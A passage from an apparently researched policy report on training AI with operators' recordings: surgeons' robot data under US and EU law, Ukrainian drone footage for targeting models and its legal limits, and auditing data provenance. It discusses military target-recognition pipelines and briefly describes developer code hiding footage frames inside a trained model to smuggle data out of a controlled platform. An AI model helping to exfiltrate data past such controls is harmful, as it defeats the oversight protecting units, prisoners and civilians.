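Whether the surgeon is a research participant depends on what the researchers study. The Common Rule protects living people "about whom" an investigator obtains information. This definition plainly covers the surgeon in a study of surgical skill. A team training a robot could argue that it is studying the robot, and that the surgeon only supplied examples. The argument is weaker when the recordings include information about the surgeon's experience or performance, as many do.

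If the surgeon is a participant, a board should find it hard to waive the surgeon's consent. Suppose a hospital has recordings of 5,000 patients operated on by six surgeons. Tracing all the patients might take years, and some will have died, but the hospital could ask the surgeons for consent within a week.

### What the FDA asks about training data

A company that wants to sell an autonomous surgical robot in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the robot is safe and effective. In draft guidance on AI in medical devices, published in January 2025, the agency asked companies to describe where their training data came from, how much they used, how well it represents the intended patients and how they kept it separate from the test data. This information helps the agency judge whether a robot trained in one hospital will work in another, but it does not establish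 whether the surgeons agreed to have their data used for training.

Normally, a company must return to the FDA before making a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, federal law has let it seek approval for planned changes in advance. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes, their risks, and the methods for collecting data, retraining and testing. A manufacturer could, for example, get approval to improve a robot's clip placement by retraining it on data from new operations, provided that each version passes the agreed tests.

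Under such a plan, surgeons' recordings continue to supply training data for the product. A surgeon who accepted the robot as a tool in 2027 might still be training its successor in 2030. One-time consent for a research project would suit this arrangement poorly.

### European device law and the AI Act

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to prove safety and performance with clinical evidence. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent body checks this evidence before sale. The regulation has no detailed rules on training data, but the AI Act adds them for AI in devices that need an independent check. Developers must use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also document how they collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection.

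Changes that took effect in July 2026 delayed these requirements for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The requirements may never apply directly, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law under which the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not apply automatically to medical devices.

The duty to record the data's original purpose could help surgeons. If a hospital recorded operations to coach its staff, the developer would have to document that, which would provide evidence for the GDPR's compatibility test. But the developer keeps this documentation for assessors and authorities, and the surgeon has no general right to read it. The duty to use representative data concerns the robot's performance, not whether the surgeons it learned from deserved a say. An assessor might object that a robot that learned 94 per cent of its movements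 from one person may have too narrow a range of skills.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025. From 26 March 2029, it will require hospitals and other holders to make many kinds of health data available to researchers and companies for approved "secondary" uses, meaning uses other than treating the patient. The requirement covers data that medical devices generate automatically, which probably includes much of a surgical robot's output. It will extend to some other categories, such as genetic data, in 2031.

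A developer will apply to a national health data access body and explain what data it wants and why. The rules expressly permit using the data to train, test and evaluate algorithms, including those in medical devices. If the body grants a permit, the developer works on the data inside a secure computer system and may take out only results that contain no personal data. The body supplies anonymised data unless the developer shows that it needs pseudonymous records. The developer must not try to identify anyone in the data.

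Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that decision later. Opting out excludes their data from permits granted afterwards but does not stop work under earlier ones. Member states may allow exceptions for certain important public purposes. This gives patients a clearer choice than American law does, though they need to know that the system exists.

The surgeon cannot opt out as the patient can, because that right covers health data about the person exercising it, and the recording concerns the patient's health. The surgeon's rights under the GDPR are a weak substitute. The right to object does not apply when the hospital supplies the data, because it would be doing so under a legal duty. The surgeon might object to the developer's use of the data, but the developer may be unable to tell which recordings are the surgeon's.

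### One surgeon's technique in a de-identified file

Suppose six surgeons at a hospital use the same robot, and one frees the gallbladder from the liver in an unusual way. The hospital removes every patient identifier and the surgeon's name from a set of recordings, then gives the video and the motion log to a company developing an autonomous robot.

The log may still be enough to identify the surgeon. Picking out one person from six takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, compared with 15.8 bits for picking out one of the Beat Saber players. The hospital also has named recordings to compare the log with. Unlike in the game, each patient's anatomy changes the movements, so the headset results do not show how accurately a log could be matched to a surgeon. But Nelson and colleagues observe that a surgeon's next action depends partly on "surgeon preference", which suggests that personal habits remain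 in the data.

Information published alongside movement data can be enough to identify a surgeon. Oh and colleagues call their seven surgeons A to G but publish how many procedures each had performed. Three of the seven have a unique count, ranging from 65 to 1,500, and a coworker could probably identify them from that number alone.

| Rule | Patient in the de-identified file | Surgeon whose technique it shows |
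|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Protected until the hospital de-identifies the file | Not protected as the operator |
| Common Rule | Usually outside the rule once researchers cannot readily identify them | Perhaps a participant, depending on the study |
| FDA review | The data should represent patients like them | No requirement to ask |
| GDPR | Protected while someone can reasonably identify them | The same, with a right to object in some cases |
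| European Health Data Space | Can opt out | No separate opt-out |

If the hospital deleted the robot's motion log, the surgeon's technique would be harder to copy, but it could still be copied from video. *SurgVIL* (2026) reconstructs approximate instrument movements from openly available surgical videos and uses them to train robot policies. These reconstructions are less precise than the robot's own log.

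Perfect anonymity would not resolve the surgeon's main grievance, because the robot could still learn the unusual manoeuvre. Data protection law, which protects people from being recognised, does not stop anyone from copying how they work.

Patent law works no better. The European Patent Convention excludes surgical methods from patents, and American law generally prevents patent holders from suing doctors who perform a patented procedure. These rules let surgeons adopt better techniques without paying for them. A developer can argue that a robot should be free to learn in the same way, because a resident who copies a manoeuvre from a senior surgeon owes no royalty.

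The surgeon can reply that teaching a resident is a choice, and that the resident joins a profession in which each generation teaches the next, while the company sells what it learned and can copy it into thousands of machines. These differences are a good reason to ask the surgeon first and to bargain over the proceeds, but not to let one surgeon veto the use of a technique that other surgeons may have taught them and that future patients may need.

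The surgeon's interest in avoiding blame is easier to protect, and American law already has a model for doing so. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can report mistakes to specialist organisations in confidence. Before anyone releases such a report as non-identifiable, they must remove details that identify the clinicians as well as the patient. The Act does not cover ordinary medical records, so it does not apply to most surgical recordings, but regulators could apply the same standard to training data.

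### Surgeons' views and the terms they work under

Limited evidence suggests that surgeons worry more about lawsuits than about robots. None of the 13 participants in *Barriers to the adoption of routine surgical video recording* opposed using videos to develop algorithms, and they expected AI to reduce surgeons' workload. All the medical professionals feared that patients would misread events in a video and that this could lead to more litigation. The sample is very small, and the question concerned algorithms in general. A surgeon who welcomes automatic operation notes may feel differently about a robot that performs surgery.

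Professional bodies have concentrated on patients too. Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, doctors should get patients' consent before recording them for teaching. Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, treats consent to an endoscopic procedure as covering the recording of internal images, and lets doctors reuse those images, once anonymised, without further consent. Neither rule settles whether a hospital may use a doctor's movements to train a machine. SAGES, an American society of endoscopic surgeons, has helped to make the recordings usable by agreeing terminology in 2021, and Hansen and colleagues divided the operation into tasks based on it.

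The literature review *Ethical perspectives on surgical video recording for patients, surgeons and society* compares recording in the operating theatre with aviation's black boxes, but omits the protection from punishment that pilots received in return for being monitored. A hospital that recorded surgeons without similar protection would ask more of them than airlines ask of pilots.

Manufacturers' terms give surgeons little bargaining power. Intuitive's *Personal Data Privacy Policy* (2024) lists movement data, video, and console settings tied to a user identifier among the information the company may collect from users of its products. The surgeon's hospital or employer may provide some of this information. Intuitive relies on legitimate interests rather than consent as its legal basis for using personal data to improve its products. It may also create pseudonymous, de-identified or anonymous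 data to develop "product improvements", a phrase broad enough to include autonomous functions.

Surgeons can decline to provide their information, but Intuitive warns that refusing may affect its ability to support some features, including training materials and performance measures. A surgeon who refuses may therefore lose useful feedback. The hospital, which signs the contract for the robot, has stronger reasons to bargain over price and maintenance than over who may use data on how the surgeon operates.

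Surgeons do have an advantage over factory workers and delivery drivers, because a hospital that has spent heavily on a robot needs people who can operate it and can't replace them in a week. A group of surgeons could refuse to use the robot until the hospital agreed to ask them before publishing their recordings and to keep those recordings out of disciplinary files.

### The case for sharing widely

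Supporters of open surgical data argue that any restriction would harm patients. CMR points to five billion people who lack access to safe and affordable surgery, and hopes that robots trained on shared data will help to close the gap. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected that the United States would be short about 10,000 to 20,000 doctors in surgical specialties by 2036, which would mean longer waits. Nelson and colleagues cite a projected shortage of 13,000 to 86,000 surgeons, but that is roughly the range the association gave for all doctors.

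Sharing also seems to reduce how much data each hospital must collect. GR00T-H, adapted with about two hours of local demonstrations, averaged 47 per cent on three suturing tasks, while a model trained from scratch on six hours reached only about 50 per cent. The team made just ten attempts per task, but the result suggests that a small hospital could benefit from operations performed elsewhere.

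The benefit is less certain to reach the people CMR has in mind. Regions without enough surgeons often also lack anaesthetists, reliable electricity and the money for a surgical robot. A policy that finishes a stitch in a quarter of its attempts does not yet reduce the need for surgeons. The argument is strongest for the next decade of research, when shared recordings can show which methods work, and weaker as a reason to release a particular surgeon's recordings without asking.

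Hospitals seem to lose little data by asking patients for consent. *The OR black box in urology*, a survey of 316 patients at a university hospital, found that 96.2 per cent consented to video recording of their operations. They ranked informed consent and anonymisation among their highest concerns, so their willingness may depend on being asked. A surgeon's refusal would remove more data than a patient's, because one surgeon in a team of six might account for a sixth of the recordings. The remaining recordings would still come from people who had agreed to their use in training the machine.

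## Military drone footage under state control

A Ukrainian drone pilot who refused to fly until the state agreed to terms for the footage would be disobeying an order in wartime, whereas a surgeon can refuse to use a robot until the hospital agrees to terms for the recordings. The people in the pilot's footage have even less say, because many are enemy soldiers and some die on camera. Any limits on the footage's use come from the state that keeps it and from the law of armed conflict.

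### From the pilot's screen to a trained model

A pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera. In Ukraine, many of these feeds also go to Delta, the armed forces' digital command system. The defence ministry keeps footage and picks out useful frames, and annotators mark and name each tank, gun or soldier in them. Engineers train models on these labelled frames to find the same kinds of object in new video. Delta then runs the finished models on incoming feeds, which will supply the next frames for training.

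The labelled collection is part of Avengers, the ministry's system for gathering and analysing battlefield video. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, it holds five million annotated frames, most of them from Delta. Played at 30 frames a second, they would last about 46 hours, so the collection is a small selection from years of filming. Developers interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* care more about which footage is selected than about how much there is. They say the footage varies greatly in quality and is often scattered across the databases of separate units. One, who builds drones for the National Guard, considers good labels far more important than the model.

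The ministry reports that its detector processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. It describes two common uses for models trained on the data. In one, the pilot chooses a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. In the other, the drone flies to an assigned area, finds its own target and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that the AI only recommends an attack and the operator decides. This is hard to reconcile with the second use, unless sending the drone to the area counts as the decision.

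Recognising a tank is a narrower skill than those that behavioural cloning copies from drivers and surgeons. The ministry describes labelled pictures and does not mention the pilots' control movements. But video alone may record some of a pilot's skill. Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of a separate video archive called OCHI, suggested in Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024) that software could study the trajectories and angles at which weapons work best. The model would then learn from the camera's path how the pilot attacked.

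### Points for verified strikes

Ukrainian units earn points toward equipment for strikes they can prove on video. A unit uploads its proof to Delta, and its point total at the end of the month determines which drones it can choose from an online government marketplace, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that analysts in Kyiv check each claim, which needs at least two supporting videos. The points go to the unit, so pilots get better drones but no personal payment.

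BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reports that in 2025 Ukrainian units earned 40 points for destroying a tank and 20 for damaging one, while the reward for killing a soldier rose from 2 points to 6. Capturing a soldier earned ten times as much as killing one. The point values are now classified. Nearly 95 per cent of the units that operate drones take part, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026).

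The scheme awards points for strikes and uses video to verify them. The ministry also values the video itself, and describes the scheme as building a dataset of verified combat in Delta that already supports AI training. *UK gets its hands on Ukraine's Avengers AI data* (Lunden, 2026) reports that Ukraine recorded 820,000 verified strikes in 2025.

This appeals to engineers because someone other than the pilot has confirmed what each video shows, but it also skews the collection. One soldier complained to the BBC that units claimed each other's hits and attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Unless annotators catch such cases, a model may learn to treat wrecks as targets. A pilot who follows a man for ten minutes, decides he may be a farmer and flies on has nothing to submit, although that recording would be among the most useful for teaching a machine when not to attack. The large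 reward for captures partly corrects this imbalance by giving units a reason to record people surrendering.

### The platform that opened in March 2026

On 12 March 2026, Ukraine's government adopted Resolution No. 310, which lets companies and allied states train models on the ministry's battlefield data. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that allies had been asking for this access. The ministry now calls the platform Avengers Labs.

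The most widely repeated figures for the size of the ministry's collection are doubtful. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage, with over five terabytes added every day. Reuters had reported almost the same figures 15 months before the platform opened, but for OCHI, a non-profit system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. The ministry counts its own collection in frames, not hours. The access is not direct either. The resolution expressly forbids access that would allow anyone to extract, copy or transfer the content, according to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the Ukrainian law firm Asters.

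A company trains a model there in roughly these steps:

1. It writes to the ministry with details of its management and evidence that it qualifies, for example as a state defence contractor. It must have no sanctions against it and no links with Russia. The ministry has 30 days to review the proposal.
2. It signs an agreement that sets the territory and term of use, any fee, confidentiality, monitoring and liability. Ukrainian companies pay nothing.
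3. It submits its training and validation code to the platform, which runs the code on data suited to the task. A company building an interceptor for Shahed attack drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds and none of trenches.
4. It gets a trained model, while the footage stays with the ministry.

Foreign defence authorities can join under a treaty or an access agreement. The resolution excludes Russia, states under certain EU restrictions on military transfers, states with seriously weak controls on money laundering, and states on Ukraine's list of offshore zones.

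The arrangement protects the archive as a whole better than it protects any single frame. Suppose a detector small enough to run on a drone is 20 megabytes and a compressed frame is 100 kilobytes. A developer whose code hid frames in the model could smuggle out at most 200 of the archive's five million. That would be useless for training a rival system, but even one frame could reveal where a unit launches its drones. The ministry therefore has to inspect both incoming code and outgoing models.

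### What a partner may do with the model

Asters' list of the terms required in every access agreement does not include ownership of the trained model. The resolution classes AI models developed in the project as military goods, which makes export controls relevant but does not establish who owns the models. A company could base a claim on its code and its engineers' work, while the ministry could base one on data that no company could have collected. A separate government document on defence technology, approved in April, urges parties to settle ownership in their contracts. Ownership is probably settled in agreements that the public cannot read.

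If the state owns a model, its licensing rules of July 2026 may apply. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the state may grant exclusive licences only after a competition, but it may allow sublicences and end an agreement if the licensee does not use the technology. At least a quarter of the licence payments must go to the authors or inventors. A pilot whose footage improved the model would struggle to qualify as an author or inventor.

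Each agreement must specify where the partner may use what it receives, and exports need a permit. Enforcing these rules is harder, because if a company secretly installed a model in drones for a third country, Ukraine would need access to the drones or a tip-off to find out.

Ukraine can cut off access to the platform, but a model already flying on a partner's drones will keep working. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, argue that Kyiv's leverage comes from the flow of new data. Russian crews keep adding cages and improvised armour to their tanks, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, explains that a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise them. A partner that loses access would therefore be left with an increasingly outdated model. Steckler and Winter-Levy also concede that a country so dependent on stronger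 allies cannot credibly threaten to withhold the data outright. This makes the power to revoke access more useful against a company that breaks Ukraine's terms than against a government that supplies it with weapons.

### British access and an American collection

The ministry announced in August 2026 that Ukrainian companies could use Avengers Labs. Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August. A month later, Ukraine agreed to admit up to 12 British defence companies on the same condition, that the data stays inside the system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Denmark signed a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

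Britain is considering using the data to identify targets, according to a defence source cited in Rozouvan's (2026) *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. Its first trial, however, is of a sensor made from buried fibre-optic cable, described in the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The sensor will protect a military site from "protestors and hostile actors" and could later guard airports and prisons. The government does not explain which Ukrainian data the sensor uses, and such cables normally pick up vibrations, so footage of people at the front may not be involved. Even so, within six months of opening, data gathered to fight an invading army was being used to develop a system intended partly to detect protesters in Britain.

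A private company also offers such footage. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of footage, already labelled for training, to its library. Peter Kant, its chief executive, did not disclose where the company got it. The ministry, a combat unit or a private archive could have supplied it, and each would have had a different right to do so. Kant expects military customers but also mentions parcel delivery as a likely commercial use.

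| Collection | Holder | Reported size | Who can train on it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs | Ukraine's defence ministry | 5 million labelled frames | Approved companies and partner states, inside the platform | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Ukraine's state defence technology cluster | Not published | More than 100 Ukrainian companies | UNITED24 Media |
| OCHI | Ukrainian non-profit | 2 million hours by December 2024 | In talks with allies in 2024 | Reuters |
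| Enabled Intelligence | American company | Over 500,000 hours | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries | DefenseScoop |

The state therefore has the most control over the ministry's own labelled frames. Anyone who obtained the original video from a unit before the platform opened may have a copy that no access agreement covers.

### Data rights in American military contracts

The United States began using drone video for this purpose in 2017, when the Pentagon set up Project Maven because its analysts could not watch everything its drones recorded. After thousands of its employees protested, Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract. The Intercept reported in 2019 that some of the project's image labellers were gig workers who did not know what the labels were for. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs much of Maven, awarded Enabled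 Intelligence a labelling contract in 2025 worth up to $708 million over seven years. DefenseScoop describes that labelling as foundational to the agency's part of Maven, but does not report whether the Ukrainian collection is involved.

Footage recorded by American crews belongs to the government from the start. The Pentagon's standard contract clauses cover what a contractor delivers, and the government's rights to that material depend mainly on who paid for the work.

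| Who paid for the development | What the government may do with technical data and non-commercial software |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Use and share it for any purpose |
| The government and the contractor | Use and share it for government purposes, normally for five years, then for any purpose |
| The contractor alone | Use it internally, with narrow exceptions for sharing |

The contractor usually keeps ownership, and the government holds a licence. Commercial software comes with the seller's ordinary licence instead. For many prototypes, the parties use a type of agreement that lets them negotiate all the terms from the beginning.

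Suppose the Air Force pays a company to label a year of drone video, and the company then uses its own money to train a detector on it. The Air Force keeps the video and can generally give the labels to a rival company, because it paid for them. The company can argue that the detector is its own privately funded product, even though it could not have built it without the government's footage. Unless the contract explicitly addresses the trained model, the two sides may not discover this disagreement until the Air Force wants to change suppliers.

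Under White House guidance from April 2025, agencies are to forbid vendors from training commercial AI on non-public federal data without the agency's consent. The guidance exempts national security systems, so Maven's own contracts set the terms for its data. Both countries' rules divide rights between a ministry and its suppliers, without giving drone crews a share of those rights or a say in decisions.

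### When orders replace consent

A pilot's consent to upload footage would mean little even if an army asked for it, because a soldier has more reason than a factory worker to fear the consequences of refusing. The points system adds pressure from comrades, because the unit would get fewer drones if a pilot withheld a video.

Pilots stand to gain from the training. If a drone can steer itself through the last seconds of an attack, fewer sorties fail. Drone pilots are also valuable targets, worth twice as many points as infantry on Ukraine's own scale for enemy losses, so any technology that lets Ukrainian pilots work from further away could save their lives. They have less reason than Kirubakaran, the packer in Karur, to fear that the machine will take their job. They are more likely to worry about what the footage reveals, such as a launch site, a tactic or a mistake.

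Drone footage may also reveal a crime. Airlines won their pilots' support for monitoring partly because the American regulator promised not to punish honest errors. An army cannot extend that promise to war crimes, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to investigate serious breaches and prosecute those responsible. A ministry that deleted footage of disturbing strikes to clean its training data could destroy evidence.

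Instead of giving pilots a choice, an army can limit how their footage is used. It could remove voices, call signs and launch positions before labelling, keep the footage out of promotion decisions, and require a new decision before anyone uses it in a civilian product. Removing launch positions has little effect on the model's performance and protects the unit as well as the pilot.

The people a drone films get no such offer. The Washington Post describes a video from April 2026 in which a Russian soldier notices a drone, throws up his hands and starts to run before the picture cuts out. A surveillance drone then films his body and zooms in on his face. His killers submitted the footage for points. No one could have asked his permission beforehand, and his family will probably never learn who holds the footage. Civilians who walk through such footage are in the same position as the cyclist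 filmed by a test car, but with far more at stake.

Data protection law does little for these people. The GDPR does not cover activities outside EU law, such as national security, and Ukraine is not a member state. A Danish company that put identifiable footage into a commercial product could not safely rely on the national security exclusion, but a Russian soldier's relatives could not challenge the company unless they knew it had used the footage.

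### Prisoners and the dead

Humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, does not forbid filming an enemy whom soldiers may lawfully attack. It protects people's dignity mainly once they are captured. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires states to protect prisoners of war at all times against "insults and public curiosity", and Article 14 entitles them to respect for their persons and their honour. Article 27 of the Fourth Convention gives similar protection to civilians in the hands of an opposing power.

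The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these conventions and visits prisoners, interprets this rule strictly enough that even a secret archive could break it. Its 2020 commentary counts as "public" anyone not directly involved in handling the prisoners, even members of the same army. On that reading, an annotator who looks at a captured soldier's face is part of the public. The commentary does not bind states, but courts and military lawyers take it seriously.

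This matters in Ukraine because units earn so many points for captures that they have good reason to upload videos of them. Letting partners train without viewing the footage benefits prisoners as much as the ministry, but the people who verify and label the videos still see the prisoners. Blurring faces before labelling would reduce this exposure with little effect on training, since a detector meant to spot infantry from the air hardly needs faces.

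It would be better to move images of the dead out of the training set and into a restricted file for tracing the missing than to delete them. The Geneva Conventions require the parties to prevent the despoiling of bodies and to treat remains with respect, and the First Additional Protocol of 1977 recognises families' right to know what happened to their relatives. A close-up of a dead man's face is gruesome training data, but it may be the only evidence of his death. In 2022, Ukrainian officials used facial recognition software from the American company Clearview AI to identify Russian dead and contacted their families, which some critics considered cruel.

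### Reviewing weapons trained on hidden data

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine, Britain and Denmark are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon rules require legal reviews of its weapons.

The article does not mention training data, which becomes relevant through the rules on how a weapon is used. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, do everything feasible to verify a target, and treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 41 also forbids attacking anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender or is defenceless because of wounds, as long as that person does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. A reviewer needs to know how often a model gets these distinctions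 wrong, and that error rate depends heavily on the model's training examples.

The 70 per cent detection rate counts the targets found but leaves out false alarms, so it does not answer that question. Suppose a camera records 100 military targets and 900 harmless people and vehicles. The system finds 70 of the targets and also flags 5 per cent of the harmless people and vehicles, which is 45. Of its 115 alerts, 45 would be wrong, or 39 per cent. The 5 per cent is hypothetical. The real figure may be much lower, but the ministry has not published it.

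The footage comes from a strip along the front, 18 to 24 miles wide, where nearly everyone still moving is a combatant. A model can score well there by classifying every person as a soldier, but doing so in a town would be lethal to civilians. The ministry's published list of targets includes infantry but no category for civilians, people surrendering or the wounded, although the dataset may contain such labels. Labeling the soldier with raised hands only as "infantry" would leave out the gesture, whether he was trying to surrender or panicking.

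British lawyers reviewing a model from Avengers Labs also cannot see the pictures it was trained on. They can test it on their own footage, and developers can have validation code run on the platform. That code would give the lawyers an error rate without showing them the pictures the model got wrong. Retraining adds to the work because states have not agreed how large a change to a model makes it a new weapon, and a model regularly retrained on recent front-line footage may change faster than lawyers can review it.

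### How far necessity reaches

Ukraine has a strong case for using the footage. It is fighting a larger army, jamming defeats many of its drones, and asking enemy soldiers for permission would be absurd. The footage could also help spare civilians if training on it improves recognition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI as currently assisting with particular functions, such as recognising targets, rather than running whole missions, so much still depends on human judgement.

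In law, however, military necessity permits only measures that are needed, not just useful, for a legitimate military aim and that humanitarian law does not otherwise prohibit. It can't excuse exposing a prisoner or skipping a weapons review, because states already took military needs into account when they wrote the rules on both.

The justification from military need also weakens as the data is put to uses further from the war. Training a detector for the front serves the purpose for which the pilot flew. Selling a British company the means to identify targets in some future war is further from that purpose, though Ukraine can argue that it gets better weapons in return. Delivering parcels has no connection with Ukraine's defence, so military need doesn't prevent anyone from asking who agreed to the use or removing every frame that shows a person.

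The main ethical objection concerns weapons that select people. The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons designed to target human beings. Ukraine is unlikely to accept this while Russia attacks in small groups on foot, but Ukraine's own practice suggests a partial compromise. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies* reports that the Brave1 Dataroom concentrates on aerial targets. Shahed drones, for example, carry no crew. The ministry could offer partners such data freely and require a specific justification and a legal review before any code runs on images of people.

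### Who can inspect a secret dataset

Myronenko told UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, that the platform follows American federal security guidelines and that major firms audit it every year. Those audits address whether an outsider could steal the footage, but they do not rule out labeling errors, such as an annotator marking a farmer as a soldier.

The ministry's own inspectors could check, but their independence is doubtful. Lunden reports that the deputy minister who explained the data plans in March has since become inspector general, so he would be examining a project he helped to promote. Ukraine's parliament has a human rights commissioner who supervises data protection, but secrecy rules may limit what the commissioner can see. In the United States, congressional committees, the Pentagon's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office all have staff with security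 clearances and can demand documents that a civilian auditor would never obtain, though they usually report on whole programmes rather than individual labels.

Visits to prisoners by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) are a partial model for inspecting training data. The ICRC reports its findings confidentially to the authorities holding the prisoners, so a state can admit it without publishing anything. It has no comparable right to examine training data, but Ukraine and its partners could agree to let a small group of cleared inspectors do so.

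Such a group could get an early warning of mislabelling among millions of frames by checking a random sample of 300. If 1 per cent of the frames labelled "infantry" actually showed civilians, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The inspectors would have to draw the sample themselves. They would also need the surrounding video, because a single frame of a man carrying a long object may not show whether it is a rifle or a spade.

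## Auditing where the training data came from

An inspector who checks a sample of military footage may find labelling errors, such as a farmer labelled as a soldier. The sample would not show whether anyone agreed to the filming or whether a developer trained a model on the footage. Civilian operator data raises the same questions about labelling, consent and use in training, and a company may say it has "audited" its data after answering only one of them.

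### Consent, quality and use in training

In a consent audit, the auditor checks whether the people recorded agreed to have their recordings used for training, or whether the company has another legal ground for using them. The auditor needs the signed forms, the version each person saw, and a list linking people to their recordings. Even a complete file can mislead, because a worker may have signed with a supervisor standing over them, and the auditor would learn this only through private interviews.

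Audits can easily miss a data owner's refusal. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes an audit of CommonPool, a huge collection of web images. The researchers looked for restrictions on use in several places, including image metadata, copyright notices and watermarks. The sets of restricted images found in each place overlapped very little. Robot demonstrations are usually made to order, but a worker may still refuse on a form, in an email or in an app.

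Suppose a search of the forms finds 100 clips that nobody should use, and a search of the emails finds 80, with only 4 clips in both. The email search found 4 per cent of the clips already known from the forms. If it also found 4 per cent of all the forbidden clips, the total is about 80 / 0.04, or 2,000. This estimate is rough, because someone who refuses by email may never fill in a form, but a small overlap is still a reason to keep looking.

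A quality audit checks whether the recordings are accurate, complete and varied enough for the task. The auditor needs the raw files, the labels and a count of the situations covered. Most of the FDA's questions about a surgical robot's training data are about quality. A recording can pass all of these checks even if the person in it never agreed to be filmed.

The remaining audit establishes which recordings a developer used to train a particular model. The best evidence is a fixed list of the files in the training run, with a log of the run and a way to identify the resulting model. Because the developer writes these records, an outsider may also want to test the model. Behavioural cloning lowers a policy's loss on the demonstrations it trains on, so an unusually low loss on a clip suggests that the clip was in the training data. This is weak evidence for any single clip, since a policy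 can predict the motions in a clip of ordinary towel folding without having trained on it.

A vendor could prepare a better test before selling its data. It could record 100 pairs of nearly identical demonstrations, toss a coin to decide which of each pair to deliver, and keep the other. If the developer never trains on the delivered clips, the policy should have a lower loss on the delivered clip than on the kept one in about 50 pairs. The chance of this happening in 65 or more pairs is only about 0.2 per cent. Such a result would be strong evidence that the developer used the batch, but would not prove that it used any particular clip. A result near 50 would be only weak evidence that the developer had not used the batch, because a policy trained on millions of clips may retain hardly any trace of these 100. The vendor would also need the policy's probabilities, which developers rarely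 share.

### Ten seconds in a kitchen

In one ten-second clip from the agency cleaner's head camera, the cleaner wipes a counter while the client's daughter walks past. To follow the clip, an auditor needs a record at each stage. The most useful tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash.

| Stage | What happens to the clip | Record that preserves the link | How the link can break |
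|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The camera saves 300 frames | Time, camera, worker's ID and the file's hash | Two cleaners swap cameras |
| Consent record | The cleaner has signed a form allowing robot training | Worker's ID, version of the form and permitted uses | The agency never links the form to the recordings |
| Redaction | Software blurs the daughter's face | Hashes of the original and the blurred copy | The copy looks like an unrelated file |
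| Labelling | A contractor marks seconds 2 to 9 as "wipe counter" | Who viewed and labelled which copy | The contractor renames the files |
| Admission | The robot company adds the clip to version 4 of its dataset | The clip's hash, the decision and the reason | Someone adds a whole folder without listing its contents |
| Training run | Engineers train a policy on version 4 | Fixed file list, code version and the policy's hash | Engineers convert the files and lose the IDs |
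| Released model | The policy ships in the robot's software | Software version and the policy's hash | The company merges policies without recording which ones |

The daughter has no consent record. The auditor would have to check whether the company has another legal ground for recording her, and whether the blurring worked.

Resale can break several of these links at once. Suppose the vendor sells the labelled clip to a broker, who merges it with other collections, renumbers the files and sells them to the robot company. The robot company receives a promise that the sellers obtained "all necessary consents", but no consent forms, so it cannot tell if the cleaner agreed only to use by the first vendor's own customers. When vendors also keep their customers and sources secret, as Memories.ai and Enabled Intelligence do, a worker may be unable to find out who bought a recording, and a buyer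 cannot find out where it came from.

The forms contain names, so a vendor has a good reason not to pass them on. It could instead label each clip with a code that gives the version of the form, the permitted uses and whether resale is allowed. Song and colleagues keep the signed forms for HABIT in a separate store that only the principal investigator can open. With a similar arrangement, an auditor could check a sample of codes with the person who keeps the forms, and the buyer would not receive any names.

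### How RoboLineage keeps the chain together

Software can record much of the later part of this chain automatically. *RoboLineage*, a paper published in June 2026, presents open-source software that does this for a robotics laboratory. Before collection begins, the operator describes the task and confirms which data streams contain the camera images, the robot's state and its actions. The software then stores every raw recording (a "rollout" in the paper).

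While the robot works, an AI vision model examines selected moments, such as when the gripper closes, and notes the stage of the task and any sign of trouble. A more thorough review after the recording gives particular weight to the final frames, because a cube may slide off a stack after the robot lets go.

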